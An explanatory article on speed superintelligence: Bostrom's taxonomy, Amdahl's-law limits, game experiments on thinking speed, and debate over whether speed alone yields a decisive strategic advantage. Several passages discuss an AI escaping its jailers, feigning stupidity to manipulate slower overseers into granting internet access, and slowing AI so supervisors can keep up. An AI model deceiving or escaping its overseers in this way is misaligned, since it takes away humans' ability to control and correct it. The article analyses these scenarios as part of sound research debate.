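# Speed superintelligence and strategic advantage

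## Three ways of being more intelligent than people

A speed superintelligence is a mind that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI) and its long-run consequences, the term describes the simplest way a machine could surpass people, since the machine would not need any ideas that a capable person could not have. Some writers on the subject think speed alone would let such a mind outmanoeuvre any government, army or company, while others think people and their institutions could keep up without much trouble.

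Suppose a mind of ordinary ability is negotiating a treaty with a foreign ministry and gets a year of thought for each of the ministry's days. The ministry must respond to a draft by tomorrow, so its officials have one day to read it, guess at the other side's intentions and settle on a reply. The fast mind has a year to prepare for that reply. It can read every precedent and write forty versions of its next proposal before choosing one. But it is no cleverer than the officials, and it spends most of the year with nothing new to look at, because the ministry sends out no news overnight. Would the extra time be enough for it to get its way?

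This mind has a speed-up factor of 365, meaning it does 365 hours of human-equivalent thinking in one hour of clock time. In the ministry's one day of calendar time (ordinary clock time), the mind goes through a year of subjective time, which measures how much thinking it does.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the standard terms in the third chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by something like multiple orders of magnitude, so a factor of 365 only just qualifies. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing group or mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. *Superintelligence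 5*, a set of notes that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group on the book, describes quality as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Grace compares the kinds of improvement to those of a baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

Each form suits a different kind of work. A speed superintelligence would excel at a derivation of four thousand steps in which every step uses the result of the one before. For collective intelligence, AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Its example of quality is the invention of general relativity, where Einstein succeeded and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed. This illustrates that adding people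 does not necessarily add insight, though the example is a little awkward because Einstein was human and the definition concerns minds beyond the human range.

Bostrom defines a mind's direct reach as what it can accomplish with the abilities it already has. He doubts that anyone can rank the three forms by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is, how many members the collective has and how well the higher-quality mind thinks. Other things being equal, he expects a fast mind to have the advantage on long series of steps that must come in order, and a collective to have it on tasks that split into parts or call for many different skills and points of view. He regards quality as the most capable form "in some vague sense", since a mind that has it could solve problems that more speed or more members would not solve. The three forms have the same indirect reach, because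 any one of them could in time build the other two.

The distinction between speed and quality is older than the book. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is superhuman only in how fast it thinks. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what more. Even weak superhumanity could involve an enormous speed-up. His example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a draft he posted to a mailing list, made the same distinction but called the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. His weak kind was a sped-up human-like brain, perhaps one copied from a person into a computer. Running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would see the world slowed a thousandfold and could think a thousand times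 as many thoughts in a given period. Bostrom added that the line between the two kinds might not be clear-cut. The 2014 scheme keeps both and adds the collective form, which people already know from experience.

### How much time a speed-up factor gives

Speed-up factors are hard to picture, so the table below converts four of them into subjective time, assuming that the fast mind thinks without a break.

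| Speed-up factor | In a rival's hour | In a rival's day | In a rival's 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 300 days |
| 100 | about 4 days | 100 days | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 14 months | about 27 years | about 820 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 2,700 years | about 82,000 years |

At a factor of 10, the fast mind gets an extra night's work done in every hour, which is roughly the advantage a well-prepared negotiator has over a busy one. At 100, it could train for a new profession during a month-long negotiation. At 10,000, it could do a career's worth of work in a day. The factors in the lower rows are larger than any difference in speed that people have seen in one another, so intuitions drawn from quick-witted colleagues are of little use there.

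Bostrom's own illustrations, which the blogger Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*, mostly agree with this arithmetic. A mind at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds, and a ten-hour read does shrink to 3.6 seconds. A mind at a million times human speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and eight hours times a million is 913 years. His best-known image, of a fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, is less exact. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would seem like a little over an hour at 10,000 times human speed.

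The table also understates the gap between a machine and an office, because people sleep, eat and go home. An official who works 2,000 hours a year works about eight hours on a working day. A machine with a speed-up factor of 365 does 8,760 hours of thinking in the same day, which is more than four of the official's working years. Most speed-up factors in the literature leave out this difference because they compare an hour of machine thinking with an hour of human thinking. These numbers are hypothetical for now, and how large a factor the hardware could support is a separate question.

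### Why a large firm is not a fast mind

Large organisations already do more thinking in a day than one person does in a lifetime, but this doesn't show that a fast mind would be nothing new, because adding up hours leaves out the order in which the work has to be done. A company with 100,000 employees does about 800,000 hours of work every working day. On a crude count, that is a speed-up factor of 100,000 over a single employee.

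Work is parallel when different workers can do its parts at the same time, and serial when each step needs the result of the step before. Reading a thousand letters is parallel work: a thousand people can read one each and finish in minutes. Answering a letter, waiting for the reply and answering that is serial, and a thousand people get through it no sooner than one. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of a job is serial and *N* workers share the remainder, the job goes faster by a factor of

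1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a tenth of the job is serial, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and a thousand finish it about 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can make it 10 times as fast, because the serial tenth takes just as long however many there are. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) collects problems that appear to be entirely serial. They include simulating physical systems, sequential decision-making and cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours' present states. For some of these grids, the only known way to find the thousandth generation is to work out the 999 before it.

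Research may be limited in the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and 10 per cent is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the last, extra AI agents can speed up the whole by at most a factor of ten, so the century's progress takes at least ten years. Bringing that down to five years would require the chain to be only 5 per cent of the labour. The paper concludes that adding agents cannot compress the chain because of the logic of discovery, not because of any weakness in the AI.

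That conclusion applies to the number of minds but not to their speed. When one insight depends on another, they have to come in order, but a faster mind can reach each one sooner. If the insights would take ten years of thought at human speed, a mind running 365 times faster would reach them in ten days, provided the ten years are spent thinking and not waiting for cells to grow.

Present-day language models show the difference on a small scale. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma3 models on a task that runs over many successive turns. In one condition, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, which is serial thinking. In the other, it used about as much computation to give many quick answers without reasoning, and a majority vote chose among them. Voting brought only a marginal gain and fell far short of step-by-step reasoning. The paper also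 notes that other researchers have found parallel sampling highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions, so the form of the task matters a good deal. One experiment with a small model is thin evidence about minds in general, but it does show that the same amount of computation can give very different results depending on how it is arranged.

A firm, then, has plenty of collective intelligence but hardly any speed. AISafety.info points out that no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that "speed does not parallelize". By its account, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game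 Go in 2010 could have done little better than to find its strongest player and let that person play. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, which voted on its moves over the internet. Arbital holds that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. If so, the collective intelligence of a ministry or a company is least useful in contests like the one in the treaty example.

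Organisations are often slower than their own members. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) declined to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Grace's notes give the example of someone shoplifting chewing gum from a store of the American retail chain Target. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than any other person could. Any intelligence the company adds came months or years earlier, when it wrote its procedures and arranged for someone to stand near the door. Planning ahead can substitute for thinking quickly, but only against moves that somebody foresaw.

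Grace draws a stronger conclusion: a speed superintelligence could do anything that a comparable collective could do, and at least as well. A fast mind can do the parts of a parallel job one after another, but a crowd cannot do the steps of a serial job all at once. One person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people find it only slightly sooner than one. To the objection that a group holds a variety of knowledge and approaches that no single member has, Grace replies that a fast mind can try different approaches at different times and can acquire the knowledge, since a three-year training takes eleven days at a factor of 100. This reply works for anything that can be learned by study, but less well where variety comes from people who want different things or have lived different lives. Bostrom kept the combining of many perspectives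 on his list of what collectives do best.

An actual AI system would probably combine these forms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and says it should need perhaps a tenth of that time or less. That definition combines the strength of a collective with a modest speed-up. The report also notes that more computing power can speed up a machine's thinking by making sequential steps faster or by running more steps in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise expects AI researchers to think much faster than human brains and to work in parallel. They might spend the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics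 that is five years old. That is a factor of 200,000, and how much of it comes from speed rather than parallel work would greatly affect what such a researcher could do with a long proof.

Forecasts of this kind cannot show how much speed contributes, because speed, numbers and quality all rise together in them. Isolating speed requires holding the other two fixed and imagining a single mind of human quality that runs faster than a human one.

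### Two meanings of "no better judgement"

Holding quality fixed could mean that the fast mind gets no more out of an hour of thought than the ministry's officials do, or that its decisions are no better than theirs. Judgement here is meant in the first sense, as how good a mind's conclusions are for a given amount of thinking. Because the fast mind puts more hours into each decision, it may make better decisions than the officials even if its judgement is no better.

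Suppose that the draft treaty contains a loophole, and that an hour of study gives any reader, fast or slow, a 1 per cent chance of noticing it. An official who studies the draft for 24 hours has about a 21 per cent chance of finding the loophole. The fast mind studies it for 8,760 hours and is almost certain to find it. The two are equally capable per hour of study, but the fast mind is far better per decision, because it goes into the next round knowing about the loophole and the official probably does not.

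The advantage depends on features of the example that may not hold elsewhere. Many people can look for a loophole at once, and if twenty officials each study the draft for the same 24 hours, the chance that at least one finds it is about 99 per cent. The calculation also treats each hour as an independent chance, but a reader who has missed something a hundred times may be looking in the wrong way and keep missing it. If finding the loophole requires an idea that neither side can have, the chance per hour is zero and more time does not help.

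From here on, "no better judgement" means no better per hour of thought. This meaning fits Vinge's weak superhumanity and Bostrom's accelerated brain, which both speed up a mind without otherwise changing it. It is also the only meaning that makes the question of much interest. If the fast mind's decisions could never be better than the ministry's, its year of study would produce the same reply that the ministry writes in a day, and its only advantage would be having that reply ready in about four minutes. That speed can matter a great deal in an auction or an air battle, but it matters very little in a negotiation with a deadline tomorrow.

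### Strategic advantage

To win, the fast mind would need a strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets one side get its way against opposition. The advantage is decisive if it is enough for complete control. Bostrom framed decisive strategic advantage in terms of world domination, and *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, adds two qualifications. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because only a ruler has to stay safe from later attacks.

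Many outcomes lie between an ordinary advantage and a decisive one. A fast mind that gets better terms in every treaty has a strategic advantage over the ministries it deals with, but it may still be nowhere near controlling them, because they can refuse to sign or cut off its electricity. Evidence that speed wins particular contests is therefore not enough to show that speed wins everything. The advantage also depends on the ratio between the two sides' speeds, so a mind with a speed-up factor of 365 has no lead in speed over a ministry whose own machine runs at the same factor.

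## The case that speed alone would be enough

Those who hold that speed would be enough claim that, past some speed-up factor, a mind with ordinary judgement would get its way against people trying to stop it, because it could spend years preparing before they had finished their first meeting about it. This doesn't mean it would win every contest. The best-known arguments for the claim are thought experiments, and several of them give the fast side other advantages besides speed. Computer games also provide some evidence, because researchers can change how fast a player thinks and count the wins.

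### Prisoners, aliens and slow motion

Vinge used the fast-thinking prisoner to answer Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to the outside and with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner could find a way to escape over a period of years. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, so five years of planning would take less than three minutes of their time.

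Vinge describes no particular escape, and the argument depends only on there being one that an ordinary person could find in a few years. However, if the escape requires a jailer to do something, the prisoner has to wait. When a jailer takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of almost four months.

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, puts a whole planet in the prisoner's place. On his imagined Earth, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that looks like a message. The first instalment takes a month and a half to arrive, and the second comes ten years later. In between, physicists and cryptographers can only think about the data they already have, and within a few instalments they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders are aliens of fairly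 low intelligence, and the humans conclude that they are living in a simulation on an alien computer. The humans study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access and gain control of machinery in the aliens' world. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from when the aliens begin to speak to them.

Those figures imply a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, some 60,000 times Vinge's. The humans also have other large advantages. They are a civilisation rather than a single mind, their average IQ is 140, and one in a thousand of them is a potential Einstein instead of one in a million, while the aliens' Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates. In his last line, Yudkowsky attributes the humans' success to their being both smarter than the aliens and faster thinkers. Commenting on Writer's *That Alien Message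 - The Animation* (2024), a post about a film of the story, titotal pointed out that the humans also have a universe's worth of computation and can run real physical experiments, whereas an AI would have only the hardware that people gave it until it had taken over part of the world.

Yudkowsky wrote the story mainly to show how much a mind can infer from very little data, so it is a bit unfair to fault it as a demonstration of speed. Even without the extra gifts, the story shows that speed can help readers learn more from a little information by giving them longer to think about each piece. The humans get ten years to study each instalment, which is about five thousandths of a second for the aliens at a factor of 60 billion.

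Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes the argument with a video. He found that when he told people one story of how AI could go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent that outcome and stopped worrying. So he shows them half a minute of people filmed in slow motion, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions and acting 10 million times faster than people do. The systems would have 10 million years of subjective time in one calendar year, and people would seem to them nearly as still as plants or rocks.

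Judging by the camera's frame rate, the footage runs only about 26 times slower than life, so the viewer has to imagine a further factor of almost 400,000. Critch's wording also implies that the machines act faster as well as think faster. This is a much bigger assumption, since motors and chemical reactions do not speed up when a faster mind directs them. Critch grants that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be dangerous. He uses the video to get people thinking, and it seems to do that.

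Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to stating the position outright. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Speed would be one such dimension, and they estimate that existing hardware could already support a 10,000-fold speed-up. As evidence, they argue that groups of people have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, as the Spanish conquistadors did, and that small advantages can compound quickly.

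The Spaniards' advantages over the Aztecs, though, were steel, horses, tens of thousands of local allies and, before long, smallpox, not faster thinking. Their conquest is evidence that a lead in a few areas can decide a war between groups of equal intelligence. Applying it to a fast mind requires the further assumption that thinking faster would produce such leads before anyone responded.

### How a fast mind could use its time

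The thought experiments conflate several advantages that depend on different assumptions. One is planning between an opponent's moves, as in the treaty example. This works only if the situation doesn't change while the fast mind thinks, and if more thinking leads to a better move.

Turn-based games meet the first condition by design, and there is some evidence that they meet the second. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models command identical armies against each other in a wargame on a grid of 15 by 15 hexagons, with enemy units hidden until they came into view. In one version, the models had unlimited time to think before acting. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, won 30 per cent of its games with reasoning switched on and 8 per cent with it switched off. The model was otherwise the same, so this comparison is about as close as present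 systems come to giving one mind more time per move. Even with reasoning, it lost 70 per cent of its games, so thinking for longer did not bring it level with the stronger models.

A fast mind can also act before its opponent notices. This may take very little thought, but it requires access to something that responds quickly, such as software or money, and it works only if the opponent cannot undo the result. It would fail, for example, if the mind emptied a bank account in a second and the bank reversed the transfer the next morning.

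A fast mind could also talk to thousands of people at once by giving each of them its full attention in turn. In the discussion of Critch's video, one commenter thought this might be enough to organise a revolution, because the mind could hang up on anyone it failed to impress and call somebody else. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human could give each of a thousand people as much attention as a human caller would. A call centre with a thousand staff could do the same, but the fast mind would also know what it had just heard on every other call. The plan would work only if people answered the phone, trusted a stranger, did not compare notes with one another and were persuaded by attention. A fast mind with ordinary judgement would be no more charming than an ordinary person, but it would have time to prepare each reply.

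The same commenter pointed out that a fast mind would not make stupid mistakes through distraction or haste. Suppose a writer makes a slip in one sentence out of a hundred and each rereading catches nine slips in ten. A first draft of a thousand sentences has about ten slips, and after three rereadings the chance that any remain is about 1 per cent. An official with a deadline tomorrow may not have time for three rereadings, but a fast mind can do them between two of the official's keystrokes if its speed factor is large enough. Rereading will not catch a misunderstanding of the other side's intentions, though, just as extra hours don't help a reader who is looking for the treaty's loophole in the wrong way.

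These advantages all draw on the same supply of subjective time, so adding them together overstates what a fast mind can do. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human has no time left for planning if it holds a thousand conversations at once. At a million times faster, it could hold the same conversations and still have about a thousand hours to think for each hour it spends talking. The thought experiments may use such enormous factors so that the mind never has to choose between these activities.

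### Slowing down a better player

Most real contests continue while the participants think, and the evidence for speed is better in contests of this kind. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other side in real time. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (2024), a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a language model played this game with artificial delays before its answers. The experimenter wanted to know whether slowing an AI down would let weaker supervisors keep up with it. The delays do not alter the model, so they should change when each decision arrives but not how good the decision is.

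The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old at the time. It received only a written summary of the state of the game, produced by software, and replied with an assessment of the position and a list of orders, such as training a worker or constructing a building. The game carried out the orders in sequence, continuing even when no new answer had arrived, which partly protected the model against delay. An answer took 6.153 seconds on average, and each 100 per cent of slowdown added another 6.153 seconds. The opponent was the game's built-in scripted player at its weakest setting.

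| Slowdown | Time per answer | Answers in 14 minutes of play | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | about 137 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | about 68 | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | about 46 | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | about 34 | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | about 27 | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | about 23 | 0 |

The model lost only one game in ten when it took three times as long over each answer, but it lost every game when it took six times as long. With so few games at each setting, it is hard to tell exactly where performance collapses. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between seven wins and two about 7 per cent of the time, but would almost never produce the gap between ten wins and none.

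The experimenter had to drop to Level 1 to find an opponent that the model could beat in real time. In earlier tests, where the game paused while the model generated its answer, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against the scripted player at Level 5, which the game labels Hard. When the game kept running, the model's win rate at Level 5 fell to zero. Even with no artificial delay, the model took six seconds per answer, which was too slow.

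A player that reasons well enough to beat a good opponent can therefore lose to a very bad one if it is slow enough. The post also claims that the model made the correct decision at every step and lost only because it was slow, but one of the post's own game logs is evidence against this. Almost fourteen minutes into a game it went on to lose, with more than 12,000 minerals unspent, the model described the game as still in its early stage. It counted its 32 workers as its army, and four of its next ten orders were for more workers. Slowness may well have put the model in a hopeless position, but it doesn't explain why the model described that position so badly.

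A commenter on the post objected more generally that nobody had taught the model to play slowly. A player who can give orders only twice a minute ought to rely on automatic defences, which fire without instructions, and build up its economy instead of managing individual soldiers. GPT-3.5 played as if it were fast, so the experiment probably understates how well a slow player can do. The experimenter replied that future reasoning models might notice their own slowness and change strategy without training. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the text interface used in the experiment, gives the commenter some support. In that study, models given extra training on the game performed on a par with human players in the Gold league, the third of seven, in real time.

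One old model in one game that rewards quick reactions is weak evidence, but newer models show the same pattern when they play each other. Li and colleagues also ran their wargame in real time, and the ranking changed a lot.

| Model | Games won when the game waited | Games won in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
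| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

The opponents differed slightly between the two versions, so it is safer to compare models within a column than across a row. The two Qwen3-30B models are the best pair to compare, because they share an underlying design and differ mainly in whether they reason at length before acting. The reasoning model won about twice as often as the other when the game waited, and a little over half as often when it did not. It made errors in 19 per cent of its commands, against 31 per cent for the other model, but took only 95 actions per game against 492. Excluding errors, it took about 77 usable actions per game against 340.

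GLM-4.6's result counts against the view that speed decides everything. It came first in real time with 178 actions per game, just over a third as many as the faster Qwen model. Its lead over that model was within the margin of error, but acting less often had clearly not hurt its results. Li and colleagues credit the efficient servers that ran it, which let it reason well without long delays. Roughly speaking, good reasoning could make up for a nearly threefold disadvantage in tempo in this game, but the slower Qwen model's reasoning could not overcome a fivefold one.

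Fighting games leave even less time to think. In a 2024 Street Fighter III tournament between eight language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo finished well ahead of several versions of the more capable GPT-4. Mezha.Media reports that after 342 matches, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an Elo rating of 1,776, compared with 1,400 to 1,500 for the GPT-4 versions. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 300 points higher is expected to win about 85 per cent of the time.

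### AlphaStar and superhuman bursts

Language models in these games are slow by human standards, since a professional StarCraft player makes several actions every second. Earlier, in December 2018, AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each, which raised the question of whether it had won by being faster.

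DeepMind announced the wins the next month in *AlphaStar* (2019) and attributed them to better decisions, not to faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions per minute, while MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678. But the human averages included many purposeless key presses, a habit known as spam clicking, and AlphaStar could save its speed for battles. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, reports the critics' claim that AlphaStar sustained more than 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time, while the fastest human cannot stay above 500 for more than a second or two. According to an excerpt on Boing Boing, Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had learned spam clicking from the human games in its training data and that DeepMind had raised its speed limit to allow for it. Five days after the announcement,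 DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed recordings of the matches and of other professional games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 495 actions per minute over its fastest five seconds, and MaNa averaged 615 over his. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. Human professionals in combat usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa found none clearly above 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had a burst of nearly 500 actions per minute, and it didn't waste clicks.

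Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to establish than many critics did. AlphaStar also had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. When DeepMind made a new version use a camera in a live match in January, MaNa won. But that version had only half as much training, and MaNa found a blatant flaw in how it managed its units, so the result is hard to interpret.

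DeepMind then tightened the limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, although DeepMind said in its October 2019 announcement that each could count as up to three on the game's own counter. Playing anonymously online, this version was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. TLO, who had helped to set the limits, found its control of its units excellent but not superhuman, and MaNa could still spot weaknesses. AlphaStar evidently did not need superhuman bursts to beat nearly everybody, but it is still unclear whether it needed them to beat MaNa five times in a row.

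Vinyals and colleagues also found that loosening the limit on AlphaStar's actions made it weaker, as did tightening it. They suggest that, with more actions available, AlphaStar spent its training perfecting the fine control of its troops and learned fewer strategies. Older StarCraft programs had little grasp of the game, and although some issued tens of thousands of actions per minute, none had beaten even a strong casual player. Their failure suggests that speed helps only once a player is competent. A speed superintelligence has human judgement by definition, so this does not refute the case for speed, but the case does depend on the fast mind being competent at the particular task.

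### What the position needs outside games

Neither player in StarCraft can make the game wait. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every game when the wargame waited for it and about a fifth of its games when it did not, so it matters a great deal who controls the pace. A ministry often can, for example by announcing that it will reply in three weeks or that no treaty takes effect until parliament has voted. Speed alone would be enough only if the slower side could not pause the important contests, either because events continue without it, as in a financial panic, or because it doesn't know that a contest has begun. Vinge's jailers are in the second position, since the prisoner may be ready to leave before they suspect anything.

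A fast player also needs something to command. StarCraft's rules give both sides an army, and the units obey orders at once. A mind that begins with only a data connection would first have to obtain money, machines or helpers from people who can refuse. The slower side can meanwhile prepare defences that work without its attention, much as the commenter on the StarCraft experiment recommended. For example, a bank can automatically block all large transfers overnight.

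The experiments cannot show how much a very large speed-up would add, because they cover factors of about two to six and the thought experiments start at thousands. They do give some idea of how slowness causes harm. GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing when its answers took two or three times as long. It began to lose when an attack could destroy a base and the model could not rebuild and train new troops before the next attack. A ministry that takes a day to respond faces the same kind of threshold. A speed-up factor of ten might be enough for an opponent that could do the ministry irreparable harm in an afternoon. If the opponent can do no such harm within a day, even a factor of a million gives it only better-prepared proposals and fewer slips, which may win good terms but not control.

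## The case that the outside world sets the pace

A fast mind may have to wait even when nobody opposes it. Suppose the mind in the treaty example wants a better battery to bargain with. It can settle on a design in a morning, but if the battery has to survive a thousand charges, somebody must charge it a thousand times to test it. At two hours per charge and discharge, the test takes about 83 days to produce one result. With a speed-up factor of 365, the mind experiences this as about 83 years.

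People who doubt that speed would be enough often point to waits like this. They think most projects worth doing are like the battery, so a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than people would finish them only a few times sooner.

### Kelly against "thinkism"

The best-known version of this argument is *Thinkism* (2008), by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly was answering people who expected a "Singularity", in which machines improve themselves and then solve one technical problem after another. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that a mind can solve any problem just by thinking about it well enough. He says that "not much" would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared on the internet.

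Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. Nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years however quickly the experimenter thinks. He also believes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which they would first have to build.

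In a scenario Kelly quotes from the people he was answering, an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. Even here, the delivery takes longer than all the AI's thinking, and the scenario allows no time for the proteins to fail.

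Kelly was writing about an AI smarter than people, and his argument applies with more force to one that is only faster. If the cleverest possible reader could not work out how cells age from the existing papers, an ordinary reader with more time could not either. But Kelly grants that AI would accelerate science, and he suggests that thinking may be a small part of science without estimating how small. An AI that achieves nothing by the next day might therefore still achieve a great deal within a year.

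### Cells, data and customers

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects far more from AI than Kelly does, yet he lists more things that would slow it down. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times faster than people. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days. Economists say that the return to extra labour depends on what else is scarce, so an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking what limits the return to extra intelligence in the same way.

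Cells, animals, machinery, people and much existing software respond at their own rates, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict however long anyone studies them. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every month, measuring the starting conditions 10,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only four months, and thinking for longer doesn't improve the measurements. Amodei also lists physical laws and human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials.

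He expects these limits to slow progress most at first, and less as AI finds workarounds, such as learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks had no workaround. That seems fair, but a workaround that takes three years to build won't help in a contest that lasts only one year.

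The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after the research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to it, they distinguish between developing a method, using it in products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades. They point out that American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. They argue that an AI could not remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

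Much of their evidence concerns ordinary users. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. A single mind seeking an advantage does not need ordinary users to change their habits, unless its plan depends on selling to them. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, put a similar objection to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation. Replacing the last human worker may take a long time, because that depends on the most cautious adopters. She was more worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially from harmful uses, which regulation and customers' preferences do not slow in the same way.

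Narayanan has another argument that does apply to a lone strategist. He told a World Bank conference that AI had finished learning from the internet and now had to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. He told Cotra that this learning would often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. A fast mind could read about shipping for a subjective century, but it could learn from running a shipping company only as fast as real cargoes moved. Narayanan said he would change his mind if AI carried skills over from games to open-ended work, or if simulations were good enough to learn from.

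### The ceiling on what speed can gain

All these arguments are about the thinking share, the fraction of a project's total time that goes on thinking rather than waiting for the world. Suppose a project takes people a time *T*, of which a fraction *f* is thinking. The thinking takes *fT* and the waiting takes (1 − *f*)*T*. A mind with a speed-up factor of *s* shortens the thinking to *fT*/*s* and leaves the waiting as it was. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

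1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to faster thinking instead of extra workers. However large *s* becomes, the project can't go more than 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

| Speed-up factor of the mind | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.8 | *f* = 0.99 | *f* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 4.8 times | 50 times | 91 times |
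| 10,000 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 99 times | 909 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 100 times | 999 times |

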